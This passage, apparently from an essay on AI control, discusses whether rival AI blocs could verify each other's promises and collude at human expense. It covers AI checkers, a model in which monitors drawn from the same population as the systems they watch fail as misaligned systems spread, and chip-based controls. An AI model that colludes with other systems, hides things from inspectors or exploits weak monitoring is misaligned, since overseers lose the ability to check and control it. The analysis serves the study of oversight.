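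In the earlier example of two equally strong blocs, it was worthwhile for one bloc to settle with the other at human expense only if the other was fairly reliable. If the blocs could verify each other's promises, they might easily meet that condition, and people would lose their leverage even though they were no weaker than before. Duclaux and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their results. They treat cooperation between programs as a model of collusion against human overseers, and suggest controlling how much AI systems can learn about each other.

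But AIs would also struggle to read each other. The obstacles that Lin and colleagues describe apply to any reader, and a bloc that expected an inspection would have a strong incentive to hide things from its rival. Copies of the same system could more easily read each other, using Tennenholtz's test for exact copies, which no human can pass. Rival blocs would probably run different systems, so they could not rely on that test.

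Perfect verification by humans would allow a bloc to make a believable promise but would not give it a reason to make one. People would therefore also need some leverage.

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people could use AI systems they trust to inspect the others. A trusted system wouldn't always have to be as capable as the one it inspected, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People could ask the inspected system to supply the proof. But someone would still have to state correctly what the proof should show, which may be the hardest part when the promise is about human welfare.

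This reply also assumes that the monitors stay honest. Mohseni models a case in which monitors come from the same population as the systems they monitor, so monitoring becomes less effective as misaligned systems spread. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20 percent of their resources and misaligned systems leave nothing. Honest monitors catch 80 percent of the misaligned systems, and those caught lose half of what they hold. The misaligned systems then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population, which could be difficult if a few developers train all the most capable systems in similar ways.

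Using an AI checker also conflicts with the advice to limit what AI systems know about each other. The checker has to learn a lot about the system it inspects, and that knowledge could help the two collude. People could reduce this risk by limiting the checker to a simple verdict and by comparing verdicts from several checkers, as long as the checkers could not coordinate.

Chips might do some of the checking by reporting which model they were running or by blocking altered models. Chips have no motives to judge, but people would have to trust their design and the factory that made them, and know that the AI could not tamper with them. People would also have to find any large stock of chips without these controls. A bloc with its own chip factories could make more such chips, so people would need to keep control of chip-making for as long as they relied on the promise.
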